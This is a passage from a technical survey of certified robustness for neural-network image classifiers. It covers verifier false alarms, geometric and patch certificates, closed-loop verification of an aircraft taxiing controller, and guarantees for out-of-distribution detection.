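They gave the images altered by up to 0.4 to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that limit. On the program's images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answer matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched 12% of the time. The proof was valid, since the predictions were as constant as it guaranteed. But the correct label had changed for many of these images, so keeping the original one was a mistake.

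The network could still score 87% because MNIST is unusually tidy, with centred, cleaned-up digits and few images that lie between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels, for example, is probably a poor general guide to whether a digit is an 8. In MNIST, however, it is a fairly good guide and remains useful after changes of 0.4. A network can rely on such patterns and still do well on the test images.

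Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. Among images altered by up to 0.3 on which people had changed their answer, an undefended network gave the new answer 33% of the time, while Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network never gave it. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced these errors, but networks trained against large changes still made more of them than an undefended one.

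For photographs, this is mostly a future problem because the certified sets are still small. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, an L2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while the best ImageNet certificates discussed above have radii of about 2. They also cite work in which L∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. But even at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues could not recognise the labelled class in about 7% of attacked test images.

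A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, so one could classify any image by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### False alarms

Ambiguous images can also make a verifier report errors that people would not count as errors. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues studied counterexamples found by the verifier α,β-CROWN. In one case, the verifier altered an image labelled "0" so that the network classified it as "6", but the altered image did look like a 6.

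For one MNIST network with ε = 0.03, α,β-CROWN found 695 counterexamples. Afzal and colleagues used nine other classifiers as a stand-in for an expert, and accepted any label that at least three of them chose. By this standard, 48 of the counterexamples (6.9%) were false alarms. When the researchers inspected the images themselves, they counted 79 (11.4%). The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its counts. For a CIFAR-10 network, inspection raised the number of false alarms from 12 to 35 out of 615, or 5.7%.

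They then had the verifier allow any label that the nine classifiers accepted for the original image, instead of requiring one fixed label. False alarms on the MNIST network fell to 22 out of 682, or 3.2%, and the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307. This change is sensible when an image is ambiguous, but the certificate then depends on the list of acceptable labels being right. If the other classifiers share a mistake, the verifier will accept it too.

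### From test images to new images

Each proof covers a ball around one chosen image. On CIFAR-10, the balls of radius ε = 2/255 around all 10,000 test images together fill less than one part in 10⁵⁵³⁹ of the space of possible images. Most of that space looks like static, which makes the tiny fraction less worrying. Still, a new photograph will almost certainly fall outside all of these balls, so none of the existing proofs covers it.

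What carries over to new images is a statistical estimate. De Palma's method certified 64.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. If the test images are a random sample of n images and p is the measured share, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.644 and n = 10,000, the margin is 0.0094, or 0.94 points, so we can expect the network to classify between about 63.5% and 65.3% of new images from the same source correctly and with a certificate. Hoeffding's inequality, which Mangal and colleagues suggest, avoids the approximation in the usual formula and gives a wider margin of 1.4 points. The usual formula gives a margin of 4.2 points for the comparison between De Palma's teacher and student networks, which used only 500 images.

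This ±0.9 margin describes how much the result might vary with other images from the same source. De Palma reports a smaller margin, ±0.24 points, which describes how much the average over six training runs might vary on the same test images. Even ±0.9 is somewhat optimistic, because De Palma followed common practice and tuned the method on the same images used to evaluate it.

The margin also matters when judging small improvements, such as the 0.7 points between De Palma's 64.4% and Melis and colleagues' 65.1%. Both groups used the same test images, so comparing the networks image by image could be more precise than comparing the two percentages.

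Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is also a lower bound on a network's accuracy on images from the same source, even if an attacker changes each one by up to ε. Their proof assumes that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the true class never changes within ε, which fails for the altered digits above. Under these assumptions, every image that counts towards certified accuracy stays correctly classified whatever the attacker does.

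However, the theorem assumes that the attacker can alter images but cannot choose which ones to alter. An attacker trying to pass a face check can collect many photographs and start with one for which the network has no certificate. If 35.6% of ordinary images lack a correct, certified prediction, finding such a photograph should not take long. The 64.4% is an average over ordinary images, and can be far too high for images that an attacker picks.

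The estimate also doesn't apply to images from a different source, such as another camera or the same streets in winter. A developer could measure certified accuracy again on labelled images from the new source, or run the verifier on each new image. Branch-and-bound is far too slow for a camera in a car, so certifying images as they arrive requires a much faster method, such as one that uses a known Lipschitz constant.

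Reporting results at a single ε also hides large differences between images. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues estimated the largest provable radius for each image by running a verifier at several values of ε and narrowing the range. They found no statistically significant difference between the radii for training and test images across 12 simple MNIST networks. This suggests that robustness on these networks was not limited to memorised images, although it does not prove that the radii were the same. Some images that were easy to attack on one network required much larger changes on another.

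### Letting the network abstain

A guarantee for every possible input is easy to state but impossible for an ordinary classifier to meet. If a network uses more than one label, it has a decision boundary, and there are inputs on opposite sides of that boundary that are as close together as one likes. One response is to let the network abstain near the boundary. A classifier is globally robust at distance ε if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε,

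F(x₁) = F(x₂), or the classifier abstains on at least one of them

The toy classifier described earlier compares the brightness of two pixels. With ε = 0.04 under L∞, an attacker can change the gap between them by at most 0.08. If the classifier answers only when the gap is larger than 0.08, it answers "left brighter" for (0.6, 0.5), where the gap is 0.1, but abstains on (0.55, 0.5), where the gap is 0.05. No change within the limit can then turn "left brighter" into "right brighter", whichever image the attacker starts from.

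Networks with a known Lipschitz constant can do the same for photographs. Cullen and colleagues describe GloRo Nets, a 2021 version that adds an extra output to the network for this purpose. Unlike certificates on test images, global robustness does not depend on where the inputs come from.

Requiring a certificate for every answer makes the network answer less often. If the LipNeXt model trained for an L2 radius of 1 abstained whenever it lacked a certificate at that radius, it would correctly classify 22.4% of ordinary ImageNet images, down from 41.0%.

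An attacker can also cause abstentions. Darkening the left pixel of (0.6, 0.5) by 0.02 and brightening the right one by 0.02 reduces the gap to 0.06, and the toy classifier abstains. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit failed checks in this way. Guaranteeing an answer under attack requires a certificate of radius 2ε around the original image, because the attacker can shift the image by up to ε and the shifted image still needs a certificate of radius ε. Abstaining therefore works best where there is a good fallback, such as a bank employee who can look at a rejected document. It works less well in a car, which cannot stop every time its network abstains on a sign.

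A globally robust network can still give wrong answers. If it labels an image of static "lion" with a large margin, it will not abstain, because the image is far from any decision boundary. Whether a guarantee can cover unfamiliar inputs is a separate problem.

### What a certificate settles

The best argument for certificates is that they can end the contest between attackers and defenders for one precisely stated threat. Robust accuracy measured with attacks can fall whenever somebody invents a better attack, as happened to the K-winners-take-all defense. But if a verifier has correctly proved that a network's label is constant within 2/255 of an image, no future attack can find a different label there. Testing cannot provide this guarantee, which Mangal and colleagues call an escape from the "cat-and-mouse game".

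They also defend the focus on tiny changes, arguing that resistance to them is a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, not a complete defence. This is reasonable, since a network that changes its answer after an invisible alteration is hard to trust with larger ones. But they concede that the practical impact of the research is unclear and that few developers use certified defences.

Cullen and colleagues accept that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to give users a false sense of security and lead them to neglect other measures. They call the likely result "security theater". This is a prediction about people, not a flaw in the proofs, and they support it mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies use as advertising. The risk is plausible, but a developer can reduce it by stating the norm, the radius and the source of the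 test images alongside every certified accuracy.

An attacker can also use changes that the certificate does not cover. If a network is certified against changes of up to 2/255 to each pixel value, the obvious alternatives are to rotate the image, change the lighting or put a sticker on the object.

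## Can the proved region match changes that happen in the world?

Most of the certificates described so far cover small changes to pixel values, but few real attackers have a reason to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, 2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker's changes would have to be undetectable to a person, and found no compelling example. Yet well over fifty recent papers on defences had limited the attacker to small changes to a randomly chosen image. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers tolerate the altered picture. Spammers draw their advertisements from scratch, so they have no original image to stay close to.

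Resistance to tiny changes may be a minimum requirement, as Mangal and colleagues argue, but a developer can't infer from it whether a network can handle a tilted camera or a sticker.

### Why a bigger ball does not help

Gilmer and colleagues point out that the one-pixel sideways shift that falls outside the 8/255 ball is usually a large change under the other standard norms too. For example, suppose a 224 by 224 photograph shows a black post, 150 pixels tall, against a white wall. A one-pixel shift turns a column of 150 pixels black on one side of the post and a column white on the other. With three values per pixel, 900 values change by the full range, so the shift has an L∞ size of 1 and an L2 length of √900 = 30. The best ImageNet certificates discussed earlier have L2 radii of about 2. Even if the picture were a smooth fade from black to white, the shift would have an L2 length of about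 1.7.

Enlarging the ball until it includes the shifted photograph would be useless, because an L∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image. A certificate for shifts or rotations needs a set with a different shape:

S = { g(x, θ) for every θ in a stated range }

Here g(x, θ) is the image x after a transformation with parameter θ, such as a rotation angle. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 10° moves its corners by nearly four pixels and can change most of its 3,072 values. But the angle alone determines all those changes, so the images rotated by up to 10° either way form a curve through the space of images.

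A verifier can cut this curve into 20 pieces of 1° each and check them separately. Two parameters with 20 pieces each would give 400 combinations, which is still manageable, unlike splitting the range of every pixel value. The number of pieces depends on the number of parameters, not on how far they move the image in pixel space.

The formula that connects the angle to the pixels makes verification difficult. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls this kind of verification intrinsically much harder than verification on a norm ball, because the pixel values vary in a highly nonlinear way. A rotated pixel rarely lands on the grid, so software interpolates, usually by taking a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels. The interpolated value rises and falls as the angle grows.

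### Certifying rotations and shifts

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, dealt with this by bounding each pixel's value between two straight lines. For example, their system, DeepG, can bound one pixel in an image of a handwritten digit as the digit rotates through an angle φ between 0 and 45° (about 0.79 radians).

1. Compute the pixel's brightness at a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, it is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
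2. Find the line that stays as close as possible to these points without rising above any of them. Here it is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
3. The line might still be too high at angles between the samples. Use a limit on how fast the brightness can change to bound the worst error. Here the bound is 0.08, plus a tolerance of 0.02.
4. Lower the line by 0.10. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the true brightness at every angle in the range.
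5. Find an upper line in the same way, repeat for every pixel, and pass the lines to a verifier that uses linear bounds, as CROWN does.

All the lines depend on the same φ, so they capture how the pixels change together, which separate ranges for each pixel would not. On CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 87.8% of correctly classified images for every rotation within ±10°, while interval bounds certified 28.4%. For MNIST digits shifted by up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0% and interval bounds certified none.

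Balunović and colleagues also tested how training affects robustness to these two-pixel shifts. They tried 100 random shifts on each image, then ran the verifier.

| Training of the digit network | Images on which a random shift caused an error | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| Adversarial, against L∞ changes | 45.5% | 20.2% |
| Randomly shifted images | 4.0% | 46.5% |
| Adversarial, on randomly shifted images | 1.0% | 77.0% |

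Adversarial training against small pixel changes did little by itself to prevent errors from shifts, so L∞ robustness is a poor substitute for testing the change one cares about. But adding it to training on shifted images made the network much easier to certify, because the gap between the upper and lower lines acts like noise on each pixel, and adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to that noise.

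In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) sped up DeepG by replacing its step-by-step searches with formulas that a GPU can evaluate for all pixels at once. For rotations within ±10°, DeepG and the new version, Super-DeepG, each certified 65 of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images. DeepG took about 40 minutes per image on an ordinary processor, while Super-DeepG took 1.9 seconds on a GPU. The difference in hardware explains part of the speedup.

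The extra speed makes it practical to use smaller pieces, which give tighter bounds. On MNIST, cutting a ±30° range into pieces of 1° instead of 6° raised certified accuracy from 86% to 98%. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations within ±5°, using a network that wasn't specially trained for rotations. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a verifier fast enough to use during training, and was the first to verify geometric robustness for an autonomous driving network.

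### Smoothing over shifts and angles

Randomised smoothing can cover transformations too. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) randomly transform the image instead of adding noise to its pixels, then take a vote among the predictions. Two shifts in a row equal a single shift if pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other. The earlier formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p) then applies, with R measured in pixels of movement. If random shifts with σ = 5 pixels produce the same label 99% of the time, the vote is guaranteed to return that label for any shift of up to 11.6 pixels, however much the pixel values change.

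Li and colleagues derive similar guarantees for changes in brightness, contrast and blur. Such changes can greatly reduce accuracy. One ImageNet classifier's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 21.8% under random brightness changes of up to 40%.

Rotation is harder because it involves interpolation. Turning an image by 10° and then back by 10° gives a slightly blurred copy of the original. Li and colleagues bound this error by sampling many angles and calculating an upper limit on how much the image can change between them. Their method certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations within ±30°, with high probability.

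Interpolation also weakens certificates for images that a deployed system receives. Mangal and colleagues' guarantee for such images relies on distance being the same in both directions. But if an attacker rotates an image, interpolation keeps any further rotation from restoring the original exactly. A certificate that covers every rotation of the received image therefore may not cover the original.

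### Certifying against a sticker

An adversarial patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a 32 by 32 image has 784 possible positions, and far too many possible patterns to check. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) covers parts of the image with masks, so the patterns don't need to be checked. In this example, 36 square masks of 9 by 9 pixels, placed 5 pixels apart, are enough for at least one mask to cover the whole patch, wherever it is.

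To certify a clean image, the defender runs the classifier on it with every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If every prediction is correct, no single patch of this size can change the defended system's answer.

Suppose an attacker adds a patch, and mask A covers it. With mask A applied, the attacked and clean images are identical, so the classifier gives the correct label, and it still does when any second mask is added. The system first tries each mask alone. If all the answers agree, they must be correct, because mask A's answer is. If they disagree, the system accepts a minority answer only if it stays the same whichever second mask is added. A wrong answer fails this test because adding mask A removes the patch and gives the correct label. If the correct answer is in the minority, it passes because mask A's answer stays the same under every second mask. If no minority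 answer passes, the system returns the majority answer, which must then be correct.

This proof works for any classifier. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, with 83.9% accuracy on ordinary images.

Traffic signs were much harder to certify. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German road signs when the classifier had ordinary training. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign can hide the digits, and without them a 30 sign looks like an 80 sign. In one network, masks at the border caused errors on about 3% of images, but the four central masks caused errors on 50% to 59%. PatchCleanser certified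 none of the 651 speed limit images.

Training on images with pairs of masks raised certified accuracy to as much as 60.0%, while the defended network's accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The gain in certified accuracy is large, but it was measured on 2,000 test images with one training run per setting. It is also unclear how the network recognises a sign whose central symbol is hidden. Saxena and colleagues want it to use cues nearer the edge, but some of those cues could be found only in this collection of photographs.

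The guarantee covers one square patch of limited size, so it does not cover two stickers on opposite sides of a sign. It still matches a printed attack better than an ε-ball does, because it allows any colours or pattern within the patch.

### Moving the camera

Rotating a flat picture only roughly imitates moving a camera. When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, and hidden surfaces come into view. The original picture has no pixels for those surfaces, so a verifier needs a three-dimensional model of the scene.

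MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2025 verification competition, uses dense clouds of measured points from indoor scenes to calculate what a camera would see from slightly different positions. The camera moves along one axis or turns about one axis, so there is again a single parameter. Kaulen and colleagues give typical limits of 0.00025 degrees for rotation and 0.00001 metres for movement, a distance a car at 30 mph covers in less than a millionth of a second.

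The limits come partly from the competition's format. The benchmark gives each pixel its own range, which discards the fact that all the pixels depend on the same camera position. Methods that keep this information, such as DeepG, might certify larger camera movements. But a point cloud describes one particular room, so a certificate based on it doesn't cover unscanned rooms.

### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

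If no exact model of the scene exists, a developer can train a network to imitate the camera. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, tried this on a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway. (The lead author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz who developed Reluplex.) The steering network receives a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels from a camera on the wing. It estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

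φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centre line, so the safety requirement is that p stays between −10 and 10. The images the camera might produce are harder to describe, because most combinations of 128 pixel values look nothing like a runway.

Katz and colleagues instead trained a generator, a network that produces a runway image from p, θ and two extra numbers. The extra numbers represent variation that p and θ do not determine, such as where the dashes of the centre line appear.

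1. Connect the generator's output to the steering network's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
2. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
3. For each cell, use a verifier to find the smallest and largest steering angles that the combined network can produce, for any allowed values of the two extra numbers.
4. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
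5. Repeat, and check whether the aircraft can ever reach a cell beyond the runway's edge.

The equations of motion for one time step Δt are

p ← p + vΔt sin θ and θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, 5 metres per second, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 metres. This is a closed-loop proof: it follows the effects of each steering decision on the next image and the next decision, whereas a robustness certificate covers one prediction.

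The proof showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position within the edges, as long as its heading error is reasonably small. If the heading error starts below 10°, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The result was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge pointing outwards, which probably cannot turn in time.

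### What the generator leaves out

The taxiing proof assumes that, at any given p and θ, the real camera image is one that the generator can produce for those values. Katz and colleagues tried to measure how closely this holds. For each of the 10,000 training images, they used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce. Most were close to the training image but not identical. In the worst mismatch, the runway's edge line was at a slightly wrong angle.

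The proof does not cover an image just because it is close to a generated one, since adversarial examples are also close to images the network handles correctly. One remedy would be to also prove safety for a small ball around each generated image. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of variation in future work.

The training images also came from a flight simulator and showed one 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day for future work. They narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced unrealistic images near the ends of the range. This was sensible and hardly affected their measure of coverage, but it shows that a proof can cover the generator's unrealistic images as well as its realistic ones.

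The 2025 competition included a benchmark that tests a generator directly. The generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate is close to the requested distance. This can detect a generator that draws vehicles at the wrong distance, but only if the second network estimates distance correctly.

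### Detectors and control loops

A car or a landing aircraft usually has to locate objects as well as identify them. The 2025 competition's benchmark for this task used a simplified version of the object detector YOLO on 52-by-52-pixel images. The network proposes 845 boxes, each with a position, a confidence score and a class. A prediction counts as robust if at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence after any allowed change to the image. This requirement would catch a missed pedestrian, but it allows the network to detect a second pedestrian who isn't there, which could make a car brake for no reason.

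Cohen and colleagues, of Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, developed Super-DeepG with runway detection during landing in mind. Their published results are for classifiers on standard image datasets, and they describe object detection as the next step.

Closed-loop verification is more advanced for networks that don't process images. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 problems. In one problem, a network controls a car's acceleration, and the car in front suddenly slows. The tool has to prove that the gap stays safe for the next five seconds, for every starting position and speed within stated ranges. The network receives the distance and relative speed as exact numbers. In a real car, sensors would estimate them, possibly using another network, and the proof does not cover errors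 in those estimates.

The taxiing network was still a competition benchmark for camera-based controllers in 2025. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) explain in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that there is no established way to mathematically model the wide range of images a real system might encounter, and that the state of the art is to replace the camera with a generator.

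### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

A specification has to state which inputs it covers and which outputs are acceptable. For the collision-avoidance networks, engineers could do both with a few inequalities about distance and speed. For a pedestrian detector, the obvious specification is "if the image contains a pedestrian, report one". To check this, a verifier would need a formula that takes the pixel values and is true exactly when a pedestrian is present. Anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector instead of a neural network. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect measure of image distance would amount to a perfect classifier.

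Katz and colleagues faced this problem even with a runway, because a direct specification would have required defining every arrangement of pixels that looks like one. They instead defined safety by the aircraft's position, which is a number, and used the generator to model the runway's appearance. Geometric certificates avoid the problem by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled and assuming that a small rotation preserves the label. That assumption is usually safe for a pedestrian rotated by 10°, but the certificate covers only rotated versions of that photograph. Covering a pedestrian in a different coat would require another photograph or a model of how coats vary in appearance.

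### The hope for world models

The taxiing proof is a small example of a more ambitious programme. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the taxiing example, the generator and the equations of motion are the world model, and staying within 10 metres of the centre line is the specification.

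Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to account for both risks with known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, but they do not expect it to predict everything exactly. They hope that AI will help people build the models and find the proofs. They argue that such guarantees are necessary for highly capable systems because the main alternatives, such as testing, do not give enough assurance.

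Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols and do not yield strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof about a model applies to reality only to the extent that the model and its input measurements are accurate. Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model well enough, such as human biology, and that advances in AI are unlikely to solve this problem in time.

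Both sides accept that a proof is relative to its model, so they disagree mainly about how good the models can become. An explicit model at least lets engineers see which assumptions to test, as Katz and colleagues did when they searched for runway images that their generator could not reproduce. Dickson's objection is much stronger for a pathogen spreading through a population than for a taxiing aircraft, whose equations of motion fit on one line and are easy to check on a real runway. But even for the aircraft, the camera is the hard part to model. AI has already helped build a strong verifier, Vibecheck, but a better verifier would not enable the generator to produce images of a wet runway at night.

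## Can a guarantee cover inputs unlike the training data?

An image of a wet runway at night is an anomalous input for a network trained only on images of dry runways in daylight. The network can fail on it even if no one has altered the image, and a proof about the daytime images does not apply. A low confidence score would at least let a person or a backup system take over, but ordinary training does not ensure one, and existing guarantees of low confidence cover only some anomalous images.

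Nguyen and colleagues found an early sign of the problem when networks labelled their fooling images of static with near-total confidence. Familiar objects can cause it too. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues rendered 3D models of objects such as a school bus in many poses, and a standard ImageNet network misclassified 97% of the poses. Standard networks of the time were about 2% accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a network got them wrong. By 2022 the best models, trained on far larger collections, got more than 90% of those photographs right. This progress does not show how the same models behave on images that are still unfamiliar to them.

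### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that almost every ReLU classifier grows more confident as its input moves far from the training data along a ray through input space.

1. A ReLU network divides this space into finitely many convex regions, and its scores are linear within each one.
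2. Take an input x and follow αx as α grows. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In that last region, the score of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed.
4. The lead of class k over class j is therefore α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + aₖ − aⱼ. For the class with the largest vₖ · x, this lead grows without limit, and softmax pushes its probability towards 1.

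The argument fails if two classes tie for the largest vₖ · x, but that happens only in a negligible share of directions unless two classes have identical vectors.

For example, suppose a network with two inputs gives class A the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and class B the score ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the point (0.6, 0.4), A scores 0 and B scores 0.2, so the network chooses B with 55% confidence. If the point is multiplied by any α above 1, A's score minus B's is 0.8α − 1. The network's confidence in A is 65% at α = 2, 95% at α = 5 and 99.9% at α = 10, even if there was no training data near those points.

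Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only moves the effect farther from the training data. Some other classifiers avoid it because every score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far away, all the scores approach zero and the classes become equally likely.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also multiplied images of random noise by the smallest α that produced 99.9% confidence, typically 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network, and then clipped the values to the valid range. At an α of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to full brightness. Across four datasets, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the clipped images.

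Training networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered by an attack, reduced that share from 99.9% to 3.4% on CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. The retrained networks still reached 99.9% confidence when the inputs could leave the valid range, as the theorem predicts.

### How anomaly detectors work

An anomaly detector gives each image a score and rejects images that fall below a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A distance detector instead looks at the numbers z in one of the network's last layers, computes their average μₖ for each class k, and measures

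(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

where Σ describes how much these numbers normally vary. With a single number that averages 2 and has a standard deviation of 0.5, an image with z = 4 is four standard deviations away and gets a distance of 16. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class.

A density detector estimates how probable the whole image is. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, point out that powerful generative models can assign high probability to images unlike those they learned from. Outlier exposure instead trains the classifier to assign equal probability to every class on a large set of unrelated images.

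Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random ordinary image gets a higher score than a random anomalous one. Guessing gives 50%. A second measure is the share of anomalous images that pass when the threshold is set to let 95% of ordinary images pass. The table shows averages over several sets of anomalous images, taken from *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023). All four networks use confidence as the score.

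| Ordinary images | Training | AUROC | Anomalous images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 98.8% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 81.6% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 90.4% | 47.5% |

A detector with an excellent AUROC can still miss a third of the anomalies. If 10 images in 10,000 are anomalous, the best detector in the table catches nine or ten of them but also wrongly rejects about 500 ordinary images.

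Results depend heavily on which anomalies the testers choose. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, handwritten digits are easier to detect as anomalies than CIFAR-100 photographs, which have the same size and style as the training images. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) measured an average AUROC of 99.5% over eight sets, including digits, birds and flowers, for a distance-based detector built on a vision transformer.

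### Small changes defeat the detectors

An attacker can apply PGD to a detector's score instead of the classifier's loss, raising the score of an anomalous image so that the detector accepts it or lowering the score of an ordinary image so that the detector rejects it. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered only the anomalous images, by up to 8/255, the transformer's AUROC fell from 99.5% to 49.5%. Altering only the ordinary images reduced it to 13.6%, and altering both reduced it to zero, meaning that practically every anomalous image scored higher than every ordinary one.

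Smaller changes can be enough to defeat a detector. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) allowed changes of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps. Outlier exposure's AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell from 92.4% to 11.0% under attack.

As with classifiers, weak tests had hidden the problem. The developers of one defence, OSAD, had attacked its classifier but not its detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that the detector's AUROC was 81.3% under attacks on the classifier but 54.4% under attacks on the detector. They also trained a detector on attacked images from both inside and outside the training distribution, and it kept an AUROC of 69.3% with both sets altered by up to 8/255. This is far better than the alternatives they tested, but it is an empirical result without a proof.

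Detectors have also failed to spot adversarial examples made from ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner broke ten such detectors, many of which failed even against an attacker who did not know which detector was in use. Adversarial examples could be made without the properties that were supposed to distinguish them from natural images.

### Guaranteed low confidence far away

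Meinke and Hein designed a classifier, called CCU, that cannot become confident far from its training data. It adds two simple density estimates to an ordinary network, one for ordinary images, p(x | in), and one for outliers, p(x | out). With M classes and equal weight on the two cases, the probability of class y is

[ p(y | x, in) · p(x | in) + (1/M) · p(x | out) ] / [ p(x | in) + p(x | out) ]

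Each density is a sum of 100 bell curves, and training keeps the curves for outliers wider than those for ordinary data. Far from all the data, the outlier density is therefore much larger than the other, and every class gets a probability close to 1/M, where M is the number of classes, regardless of the network's own output.

In a one-dimensional example with ten classes, the ordinary data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the outliers follow one with a standard deviation of 2, both centred on zero. Even if the network itself is always 100% confident, the combined confidence is 70% at x = 0, 38% at x = 2 and 10.4% at x = 4.

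The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class's confidence can exceed (1 + ε)/M, for any chosen ε. The same formula bounds the confidence within a ball around a given image. Meinke and Hein computed such balls around 200 images of pure noise, limiting confidence to 11% on ten-class tasks. They then attacked other detectors within the same balls. On all five datasets, the attack on outlier exposure always found an image with higher confidence than the network typically gave to ordinary images. CCU was only slightly less accurate than the basic network, with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10 compared with 5.6%.

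CCU's bell curves are too crude to separate photographs of dogs from those of chimpanzees. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that CCU gave no useful guarantee around such images, and an attack with changes of 0.01 cut its AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 93.0% to 23.3%. Franco and colleagues add that low confidence far from the training data does not necessarily improve detection, because software normally restricts inputs to a fixed range.

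### Guaranteed low confidence near an anomalous image

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD, covers anomalous images that look more natural. It uses interval bounds to limit how far any class can lead any other within a ball around an outlier. If no lead can exceed u, then with K classes the confidence cannot exceed

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e⁻ᵘ)

If no class's score can exceed another's by more than 1, a ten-class network's confidence can be at most about 23%. GOOD trains the network to reduce these possible leads on a large set of outliers, and the resulting confidence bound is also low for many images outside that set. For one CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee, the bound guarantees that a CIFAR-10 network's confidence stays below 22.7% after any change of up to 0.01 per pixel value.

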